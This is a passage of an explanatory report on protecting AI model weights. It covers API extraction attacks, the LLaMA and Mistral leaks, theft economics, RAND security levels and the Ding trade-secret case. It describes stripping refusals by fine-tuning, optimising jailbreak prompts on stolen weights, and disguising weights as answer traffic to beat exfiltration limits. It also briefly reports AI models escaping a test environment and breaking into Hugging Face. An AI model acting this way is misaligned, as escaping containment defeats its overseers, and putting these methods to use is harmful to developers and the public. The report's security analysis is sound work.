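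Both companies restricted queries that combine a logit bias with log probabilities. The attack is still possible, but Carlini and colleagues estimated that it costs about ten times as much. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the output space of a model like GPT-3.5-turbo would cost $512 with log probabilities and $16,384 without them, but they assumed a slower search than the best one available. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

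Removing the logit bias would stop the attack, but honest users need it to block unwanted words, make a model answer in a fixed format, and steer its style without fine-tuning. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would still let them block words and, to some extent, control the format. Operators could also add noise to the logits, which makes the answers less useful, or limit the number of biased queries per prompt, which requires tracking every customer's queries and guarding against people who open many accounts.

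Carlini and colleagues also suggest disguising the model's hidden size, and they made GPT-2 Small look as if it had 1,024 dimensions. The operator adds extra columns to $W$ and feeds them small random numbers, which barely affects the answers. Another option is to put a nonlinear step inside the last layer, but the extra layer would be very large.

Users have fewer ways to see a model's probabilities than they once did, though the restrictions vary. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to many providers, and obtained log probabilities from 164 of the 710 endpoints it could reach (23%), including some served by xAI and Microsoft's Azure. Most of these providers returned them for the 20 most likely tokens. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta therefore seem to have overstated the restrictions when they wrote, in *Every Language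 Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (late 2025), that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering log probabilities, and only for a few models.

Without a logit bias, twenty log probabilities are not enough for the last-layer attack, because each prompt reveals a different set of tokens. They can still reveal the numerical precision of the logits. Log probabilities are logits shifted by a common amount, so Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, searched for a shift that would turn all 20 back into numbers that a particular storage format can represent. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 computed their logits in a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one.

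### Earlier work on recovering models by query

Researchers had been recovering much simpler models for years. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, trace the subject back to 1991. In 2016, Florian Tramèr and others recovered logistic regression models, which compute a single probability $p$ from the inputs $x$. For such a model,

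$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

so every answer gives one linear equation in the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. A model with 100 inputs has 101 unknowns, and 101 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them.

Neural networks are harder because they contain nonlinear steps. A common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and others showed how to recover ReLU networks with any number of layers by searching for inputs at which one unit is just about to switch on. At such an input $x$, the attacker adds and subtracts a small change $\delta$ and computes

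$$f(x+\delta) + f(x-\delta) - 2f(x)$$

This is zero where the network $f$ behaves like a straight line. At the switching point it is proportional to $|w\cdot\delta|$, where $w$ contains the unit's weights. Changing one input at a time therefore reveals the relative sizes of the weights, and further queries determine their signs. The attacker recovers the first layer this way, then moves to the next.

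Later work made the method faster and extended it to networks that return only a label. Liu and colleagues used it to recover small image-recognition networks without knowing their architecture in advance. The pattern of zeros in the recovered weights shows which part of the image each unit takes as input, and therefore how the layer is built.

These methods require the attacker to change inputs by tiny amounts and read outputs at high precision, and a language model's API allows neither. The 2024 attack avoided this problem by starting from the last layer, which is linear.

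### What researchers have recovered since 2024

Some later work recovers more of the last layer. If a model rescales its hidden states to a fixed length, they all lie on a sphere, which the last layer stretches into a high-dimensional ellipse. In a 2025 study, Finlayson and colleagues fitted this ellipse to the outputs of a model with 1 million parameters and recovered, with small errors, how its last layer stretches and rotates the sphere.

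The number of queries grows with the cube of the hidden size $d$, because fixing the ellipse takes about $d^2/2$ complete outputs and each output takes about $d$ queries. At September 2025 prices, the data would have cost about $1,000 for Babbage-002, over $150,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. Fitting the ellipse takes time proportional to $d^6$, which the researchers roughly extrapolate to thousands of years for the 70-billion-parameter model. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) still gives about $d^3$ as the lowest known number of queries needed.

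The common amount that an attacker could add to every logit is also recoverable. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered it by exploiting how computers round numbers. In the usual 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two, so it is twice as large just above 32 as just below it.

Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28 in one model and 29.875 and 27.875 in another. Both models give the same probabilities. The attacker adds 2 to the first logit and slightly more than 4 to the second. In the first model, both sums round to 32 and the tokens tie. In the other, the sums stay below 32, where the rounding is finer, and the second token wins. If the first token wins ties, the two models choose different tokens, so the attacker can tell the models apart.

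With such queries and a known range for the logits, Chen and Gong could determine two exact logits from at most 52 token choices, without seeing any probabilities. They combined this with the older method to recover the last layer of a tiny model (512 tokens and a hidden size of 64), leaving only $G$ unknown. This took almost 1.4 million token choices in the smaller experiments. They also recovered individual logits from a small Qwen model running on three widely used serving programs, but did not test commercial services. Operators can block the method by subtracting the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias. In a test with 9,216 random biases, this subtraction never changed the chosen token.

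Other researchers have begun to recover the inner parts of transformers, under conditions that no commercial API offers. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that about $d^2$ queries are enough to recover a single attention head, the simplest form of the step in which a model mixes information from different tokens. Inputs containing one vector reveal how the head turns vectors into output, inputs containing two reveal how much weight it gives each of them, and every answer again gives a linear equation. Real models run many heads side by side, and the paper also shows that queries can't always identify the parameters of such a group.

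Zheng, Chen and Dong recovered a complete transformer block in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (December 2026). A block is the unit of attention and other layers that a transformer repeats dozens of times. The largest one they recovered had just over a million parameters. They aimed to recover only combinations of the parameters that give the same outputs, not the stored values themselves. Their copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than one part in a million with 32-bit arithmetic, and by less than 1% with the coarser 16-bit format common in commercial models. They needed about one query for every two to four parameters.

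They also report that another team recovered small artificial models with several layers in November 2026. That team used much more precise arithmetic than commercial models do, and it could see the final internal vector for every token.

### Why the method stops at the last layer

An attacker who has recovered $\tilde W$ can use it to calculate the hidden state from the logits, and so observe the output of the layers below the last one, up to the unknown $G$. In the four-token example, the logits $(5,5,10,0)$ correspond to the hidden state $(2,1)$ in the attacker's version. The same calculation works for any prompt.

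The rank calculation can't go past the last layer. It worked there because a linear step had spread $d$ numbers over a much larger vocabulary. The hidden state has only $d$ numbers and uses nearly all of its $d$ dimensions, so computing its rank gives no new information. The hidden state is also a rescaled sum of contributions from every block in the model, and each block contains nonlinear steps. The researchers' blog post notes that even one nonlinear step would defeat the attack, and that extending it directly to the whole model is probably impossible.

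The methods that do handle nonlinear steps require the attacker to choose the input exactly. Zheng and colleagues could feed any list of real numbers into their block and read its raw output. A customer of a commercial API can only choose tokens, and there is no token a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog." The blocks in the middle of a model get their input from earlier blocks, whose weights and outputs the attacker doesn't know. Rounding also erases small differences before the answer leaves the company's computers.

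Model size is another obstacle. Even at the best rate Zheng and colleagues achieved, about one query for every four parameters, extracting a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 18 billion queries, each returning a full internal vector.

A successful imitation also doesn't show that an attacker has found the original weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) reconstructed small networks using privileged access to their internal values. Without one part of that access, they got more of the signs wrong, but the finished copy's predictions still closely matched the original's. An attacker who only wants a model's abilities can accept such errors, but getting the exact weights would require stealing the file.

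## What a stolen weight file is worth: the LLaMA leak and after

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters. Meta gave the weights only to selected researchers, and CyberScoop reported that it decided on each application separately. On March 3, someone posted a link to the files on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). The leak is still the best evidence of what happens when the weights of a capable model escape, because people used the files openly and described what they did.

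### How LLaMA escaped

Meta was already sending complete copies of the weights to outsiders, and apparently one of them passed a copy on, so nobody had to break into Meta's computers. The link led to a torrent, a form of file sharing in which everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. One user proposed adding the torrent to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process but defended its policy of restricted release.

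The leaked files were valuable. Meta's researchers had reported that the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most tests. On March 10, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that could run the smaller LLaMA models on a laptop. Three days later, Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, made by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. They put the total cost at under $600.

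*Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that the Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed releasing them with Meta. This made little difference, because the team had published its training examples and method, and another programmer soon released code that let anyone with the LLaMA torrent train a similar model in a few hours on one gaming graphics card.

At the end of March, researchers from several US universities released Vicuna, a fine-tuned LLaMA that had cost them about $300 to train. To respect Meta's license, they published only the difference between the two sets of weights:

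$$\Delta = W_{\text{Vicuna}} - W_{\text{LLaMA}}$$

$\Delta$ is useless on its own, but anyone with the original LLaMA weights can add $\Delta$ to them and get Vicuna, whether or not Meta approved their copy.

Meta sent takedown notices, including one to GitHub about a program that downloaded the weights. Such notices work against a company that hosts a file at a known address, but not against copies on private computers, which are as good as the original and run without any contact with Meta. In July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta published the weights of a better model, Llama 2, and allowed most businesses to use it for free, so by then there was little left to protect in the first model.

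The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish responded to the leak by predicting "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." It is hard to say whether this came true, since people can seldom tell from a phishing email which model wrote it. *Runaway LLaMA* instead argued that earlier open models had so far done much more good than harm. It also pointed out that the leak perversely let criminals use LLaMA freely while conscientious researchers still had to wait for Meta's permission.

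### The Mistral leak

In late January 2024, an unknown user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and a link appeared on 4chan. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, soon confirmed that the model was one of his company's. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* quotes him as blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.

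The customer's copy was quantized, meaning Mistral had rounded the weights to save space, which reduced the model's quality somewhat. It was also watermarked, which can help a company identify the customer who leaked a file but not recover the file. Mensch left a comment on the model's Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, and didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the model.

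Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model was old. The company had trained it from Llama 2 and finished the main part of that work in September 2023. Even so, The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the leaked model matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, in most early tests by users. In one test, only GPT-4 did better. So a rounded copy of a four-month-old model was still close to the best that anyone could download.

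The LLaMA and Miqu weights were both leaked through people the developers had chosen to trust. The consequences differed mostly because of what else was available at the time. LLaMA gave the public a kind of model it had never had, while Miqu was only slightly better than models that were already free.

### The cost of making and the cost of copying

Someone who steals a model's weights pays only to move a file and avoids the large computing cost of training the model. Anthropic has recently made that training cost easier to estimate. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world at the time.

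An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about $10^{15}$ operations per second. Suppose training achieves 40% of that and each chip costs $2 an hour to rent. Then $10^{26}$ operations take

$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{15} \times 3600} \approx 69 \text{ million chip-hours}$$

and cost about $140 million. Newer chips or coarser arithmetic would lower this figure. It also leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, which can easily cost more than the final run. In its prospectus, Anthropic put the cost of training a frontier model only at "many millions of dollars", according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

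Now take a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The file is a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second can move it in

$$\frac{8\times10^{12}}{10^{10}} = 800 \text{ seconds}$$

or a little over 13 minutes. At a typical cloud price of nine cents per gigabyte of outgoing data, the transfer costs $90. The file would also fit on a portable drive.

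The comparison slightly favors the thief because it leaves out the cost of breaking in. RAND assumed that the most serious state operations could spend up to $1 billion on a single target. A theft at that price would cost more than the training run, so it would make sense only for someone who wanted more than savings on computing.

### What a thief gets

The most obvious gain from a stolen weight file is free use of the model, with no account to suspend and no logs of the prompts. A criminal may value that privacy more than the money saved.

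The holder can also change the model, as the makers of Alpaca and Vicuna did. One change is to remove its safeguards. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat to stop refusing harmful requests, using one graphics processor and less than $200, far less than Meta had spent on teaching it to refuse.

Other safeguards are separate from the weights. Anthropic runs programs called classifiers that block dangerous questions about biology. In 2026, a few outside contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic models outside their assigned work. One of those models, Mythos Preview, was among the company's most capable and ran without this blocking, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Someone who stole only the weights would also have a model without it.

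A stolen copy also makes it easier to attack the original. A user who tries thousands of hostile prompts through an API sees only the model's text output and may lose their account. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how each change to a prompt alters the probability of a forbidden answer, and keep improving the prompt in private. Because the two models are identical, a prompt that works on the copy will also work on the original unless the operator's filters or hidden instructions prevent it.

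The owner's losses are harder to quantify. Anthropic discusses theft and distillation together in its securities filing. According to the summary by CTB with Zhou Zhou, Anthropic warned investors that copying could let competitors launch cheaper products and reproduce Claude's abilities without its safety controls, and could also raise national-security concerns. Such a filing has to list anything that might go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence about how likely theft is, but it does show which harms the company thinks investors should know about.

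### What a thief still lacks

A model with a terabyte of weights needs more than a terabyte of fast memory to run at a useful speed. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes and costs several hundred thousand dollars. It could just hold the model and answer a modest number of users. A criminal group could afford one, and a state could do so easily. To serve millions of customers, a rival with a stolen file would still need data centers. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, though part of that is for training new models.

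The rival would also need customers. A business that uses Claude has usually built it into its software and compliance procedures. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a report for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, but argues that the cost of switching suppliers doesn't fade in the same way. And few large companies would knowingly buy a stolen model, since they too could be liable under trade-secret law.

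The file also leaves out most of the company's research know-how, such as the choice of data, the order of the training stages and the lessons of failed experiments. Without that know-how, a thief can adapt the stolen model but can't easily develop the next version.

A stolen model's successor may already exist at the time of the theft. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had a more capable system than its best public model and did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), points out that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Anyone who stole Fable 5.2 that month would have had a weaker model than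 Anthropic was already using internally.

### How quickly the file loses value

Kaplan writes that improved algorithms have driven the growth in capabilities in recent years more than additional computing has. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the research group Epoch AI combined models' scores on many tests with estimates of the computing used to train them, and found that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year.

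If $C_0$ is what the computing for a model cost when it was new, the cost of matching it $t$ years later is then

$$C(t) = C_0 \times 6^{-t}$$

The cost of matching a model halves every 4.6 months, so one that took $140 million of computing would take about $57 million to match after six months, $23 million after a year and $4 million after two. This decline is somewhat faster than PitchBook's figure of six to twelve months, though PitchBook was describing a lead over competitors and gave no calculation.

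The cost of matching a model may now be falling even faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, of how much Anthropic's AI systems speed up its research. Cotra concludes that progress at the company is already at least twice as fast as before AI contributed much to the work. If efficiency gains had also become twice as fast, this cost would halve in a little over two months. But METR studied only one company's progress, and faster progress there doesn't automatically make it cheaper for anyone else to catch up.

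The main weakness of the calculation is that the cost of matching a model falls only for people who know the better methods, and the leading companies keep many of those methods secret. A competitor with plenty of chips but methods two years out of date would, at Epoch's rate, need 36 times as much computing to produce the same model. For that competitor, the file in the example is worth up to $5 billion of computing rather than $140 million. Kaplan's account therefore suggests that weights lose value faster for Anthropic's peers but are worth more to everyone further behind, at least until the methods spread.

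The figure of $10^{26}$ operations may also not apply to the models most worth stealing. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that the figure covers only "most" of the year's Claude models, so the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

Another way to measure how fast weights lose value is to look at how soon an equally good model is available for free. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Epoch AI also reports that the leading score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so three months corresponds to about 3.5 points, roughly the margin of uncertainty on a single model's score. Kimi K3's results in July 2026 suggest that the gap is still a matter of months.

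These averages may understate the gap. Open-weight models may match a closed model on tests and still be worse at long or unusual tasks. They also trail the best released models, so they are further behind any better models that companies have not released. A thief who copied a released model would gain a few months over people who waited for an open-weight equivalent. A thief who copied an unreleased one might gain much more, and would have a model that customers could not buy.

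### RAND's five security levels

In 2024, when RAND published its study of how to protect weights, the leading AI companies had said little about the subject. The researchers identified 38 routes of attack and sorted them into nine groups. Many are familiar from other kinds of burglary and hacking, such as running malicious software, using stolen passwords, tampering with equipment before delivery, entering a building, and bribing or threatening an employee. A few are specific to AI. The researchers could point to real uses of most of the routes, usually against companies in other industries.

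They then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each one should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Largest operation RAND had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
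| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

The researchers advised companies to keep all copies of their weights on a few closely watched systems, reduce the number of people with access, and prevent the programs that use the weights from sending them elsewhere. They thought level 5 was out of reach at the time and would take years of work and help from governments.

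The levels are useful because they specify which attackers a company is secure against. Their weakness is that RAND measured attackers in people, time and money, and AI agents can now do much of a skilled hacker's work. An attack that took ten people several months in 2024 may take fewer people today. A company that met level 3 then and hasn't changed its security since probably no longer meets it.

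### What the companies promise

Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 Security Standard in May 2025 to protect its model weights from theft. It promised to resist groups including criminal hackers, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programs that attack many targets without using new methods. This is close to RAND's level 3. But Anthropic excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders," an exception it had widened about a week before adopting the standard.

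Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because the file is so large, a thief must either take a long time or cause a noticeable burst of traffic. Copying out the terabyte in the earlier example takes 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, and about three months at 1 megabit per second. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and said it hoped to make them tight enough to stop even an intruder who had taken over much of its network. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its research systems could send data only to approved addresses.

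A limit of this kind works best where little data needs to leave, as on a training cluster, and is harder to apply to the computers that answer customers. A service that writes 100 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, would send about 400 gigabytes of legitimate traffic. An intruder who could disguise the weights as answers would need to increase that traffic by only a tenth to take the whole terabyte in 25 days. Rounding the weights to half a byte each, as in the Mistral leak, would halve the time. The limit also wouldn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

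### What outsiders can check

Nearly everything known about these protections comes from the companies. The most detailed outside challenge, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is based on Anthropic's published policy rather than an inspection. Anthropic runs Claude in data centers that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, some of which compete with it. The post argues that a determined espionage team at one of these companies could probably reach the weights, since the company controls the buildings and machines, and that Anthropic has promised to resist such teams.

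The answer depends on who counts as a "sophisticated insider." If the term includes an engineer at a cloud company who can get into the machines, Anthropic never promised to stop that person. Under this reading, Anthropic keeps its promise, but the promise covers much less than the phrase "corporate espionage teams" suggests. Outsiders can't determine how many people have such access, and the policy is vague enough to support either reading.

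Anthropic seems to agree that its protections needed to improve. In its prospectus, the company disclosed that it had delayed training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its defenses against weight theft. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Amodei wanted to improve "the security guarding its model weights" and the model's alignment. Amodei may extend the delay if progress by January is too slow, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

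The six-week delay is better evidence than a written policy, because Anthropic gave something up. At the rate Epoch's index has been rising, six weeks of progress equals about 1.6 points. The real loss is probably smaller, since Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime. The delay isn't evidence of how secure the weights were before or will be afterward.

### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

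As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an outsider breaking into a leading AI company and taking the weights of one of its best closed models. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. People with permission to hold the LLaMA and Miqu files leaked them, and the best-known criminal case, against a former Google engineer, concerned trade secrets other than model weights.

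Two incidents in 2026 could be mistaken for thefts of model weights. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) mentions the break-in as an example of AI systems getting out of their tests, not as a theft of weights. Most of the weights on Hugging Face are free to download, though companies also keep private models there. The incident matters more because it showed that AI systems can carry out intrusions that RAND expected from people.

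In the other incident, the contractors used an API key they had obtained through the flaw to access Mythos Preview and other Anthropic models without authorization. The Next Web reports that the company learned of this from an outside tip in April and cut off access within 90 minutes, but that the contractors had already had access for several weeks. Anthropic reported that nobody took any weights. Closing the account ended the contractors' use of the models, which it would not have done if they had taken the weight file.

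The lack of a confirmed theft is only moderately reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. A company that does notice has reasons to keep quiet, and a state that steals weights to use them in secret has no reason to publish them. Public leaks have occurred, but they are the easiest kind to detect.

### Whether secrecy still matters

If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best closed ones, the damage from a theft seems limited. LLaMA's history supports this argument. Meta's restrictions held for only a week before the leak, the company dropped them within five months, and people used the leaked files mostly for experiments that *Runaway LLaMA* described as valuable. Outsiders could also study faults that the model's makers might have missed. On this view, companies should put less effort into guarding files that will soon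 be commonplace and more into preparing for everyone to have them.

The LessWrong user backslashN worries that if training a frontier model takes fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, governments can't slow the spread of dangerous abilities by watching only the largest computing clusters. By the same reasoning, protecting weights from theft can't slow it for long either, because other groups will train their own models.

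But LLaMA was a weak model by current standards, and its leak is limited evidence about what would happen if a model that can find flaws in widely used software were stolen. If the weights of such a model stay secure for even three months, defenders can use that time to repair their systems before attackers have the same abilities. Security that only delays a model's spread can therefore be worth its cost, just as it can be worth keeping a software flaw secret until there is a fix.

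Open release and theft also put different models into circulation. A developer who publishes weights chooses the model and can test it first or leave dangerous material out of its training, while a thief may take a model that its owner has decided is too dangerous to sell. The argument from openness is convincing for models that already have a free equivalent, but a well-funded thief has the least reason to steal those.

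## Model weights as trade secrets: the Google engineer's case

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers. The secrets concerned the chips, machines and software that Google uses to train and run its models, and did not include model weights. But Ding's lawyers disputed nearly every part of the legal definition of a trade secret, and a company whose weights were stolen would have to prove that the weights meet that definition.

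### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that helps graphics processors run efficiently in its data centers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied confidential files from May 2022 to May 2023. He pasted their contents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs to a personal Google Cloud account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents, with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

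Prosecutors relied on 105 of these documents, which they sorted into seven categories. Three covered Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and the systems built from them. Two covered systems of graphics processors, and two covered a network card that moves data quickly between machines. The public record doesn't describe each of the other documents, but Ding's method makes it very unlikely that they included a large model's weights, because a trillion weights would fill 200 million pages at 5,000 numbers to a page.

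Less than a month after the first upload, the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month. By the end of May 2023, Ding had also founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He sent colleagues there a document about Google's platform that read, in part, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it." He did not tell Google about either company.

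Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files from China. He told an investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Meanwhile, a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at a Google entrance to make it look as if he was in the office. At the end of the month, Google learned that Ding had pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It then searched his network activity logs and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

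### The verdict and the sentence

The first indictment, in March 2024, contained four counts of theft (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). By February 2025, prosecutors had increased the theft counts to seven, one for each category of trade secret, and added seven counts of economic espionage. That crime also requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body acting for one. The jury took three hours to find Ding guilty on all 14 counts (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*).

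Judge Vince Chhabria upheld Ding's theft convictions in June. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. In August he acquitted Ding of espionage, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

The espionage counts failed largely because of timing. The thefts prosecutors presented to the jury ended in April 2023, but most of the evidence about the Chinese state dated from that autumn, when Ding applied to a government talent program and planned to sell to state bodies. Prosecutors later pointed out that he had downloaded the files to his own laptop in December, but Chhabria replied that they had not argued at trial that the download was a theft. Chhabria wrote that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed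 an intent to make money off the Chinese government," as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Restitution compensates a victim's losses, and Google still had its designs, so the restitution amount is a poor measure of their value.

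Both sides are appealing. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* mentions Ding's appeal, and ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is challenging the espionage acquittal. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the startup program that had invested in it, and on three linked companies.

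If the acquittal stands, someone who steals weights for a private company, even a Chinese one, will usually face only a charge of trade secret theft, which carries up to ten years in prison per count regardless of what the secret is.

### Whether a weight file meets the definition

US federal law defines a trade secret the same way in criminal and civil cases. The information must have economic value because it is not generally known or readily ascertainable by proper means, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.

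Ding's lawyers argued that much of the technology was already public in Google's patents, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury therefore had to mark which of the documents were trade secrets. A closed model's weights more easily meet the requirement that a trade secret not be publicly known, because even someone who knew the architecture and had all the training data could not work out the exact weights without repeating the training run in every detail.

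Some weights may still be readily ascertainable. OpenAI would have had trouble claiming Ada's last layer as a secret once a cheap method of computing it from the model's outputs was public, though the rest of the model would have stayed protected. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model can claim only what its own training changed, since anyone can download the original.

Ding's lawyer compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle and argued that the real economic value came from Google's billions of dollars of infrastructure. Prosecutors answered that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process." The puzzle argument is weaker for a weight file, because anyone with suitable hardware can run it immediately. But the file's value has to come from its secrecy, and that value shrinks as free models become as capable. The owner of an old model might have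 to argue that its weights are still valuable because they would help attackers find prompts that work on a product still in use.

The dispute over Google's security was closer. Google had guards, cameras, badges, two-factor authentication and software that flagged an employee who seemed to be in two places at once. It also limited network access from China. Prosecutors alleged that only employees who needed the secrets for their work could access them. The defense replied, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), that more than 160,000 people could open many of the 105 documents and that some carried no confidentiality notice.

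The guilty verdict fits the general rule that a company must take reasonable measures to protect a trade secret, not perfect ones. A company whose weights are vulnerable to a foreign intelligence service can still have a trade secret in them. Its claim would be weaker if thousands of employees could copy the file without leaving a record. Sharing weights with a cloud provider or a customer doesn't normally end trade secret protection if the recipient has promised confidentiality and the owner takes that promise seriously.

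### Taking a secret and hiring the person who took it

Google had authorized Ding to read confidential files for his work, but this was no defense because the theft statute also covers unauthorized copying. An engineer who is allowed to run a model but sends its weights to a private account would be in the same position. Ding's lawyers stressed that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, but the crime doesn't require any of that. The thief must intend to benefit someone other than the owner, and must know or intend that the owner will suffer harm.

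A company that hires someone who stole trade secrets is harder to hold liable than the thief. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had obtained xAI's secrets through employees it hired, including the engineer Xuechen Li. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit on June 15, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI had already revised its complaint once, and that Lin did not let it do so again. She ruled on xAI's allegations before any trial, so the decision doesn't establish what Li took.

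A company suing over stolen weights would probably have better evidence than one suing over know-how. It could compare its weights with the defendant's number by number, and even a fine-tuned copy would usually be very close to the original. Before it got access to the defendant's file, it might use the method Finlayson and colleagues proposed, which can identify a model from the space its logits occupy.

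In Europe the definition of a trade secret is nearly the same. The EU set it in a 2016 directive, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. Criminal law differs more. English law has no general offence of stealing a trade secret, because its courts don't treat information as property. The UK's National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to take trade secrets for a foreign power, but the offence requires the kind of link to a state that Judge Chhabria found missing. An English prosecutor with the evidence against Ding would have needed another charge, such as fraud by abuse of position.

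### Why copyright, patents and contracts fit poorly

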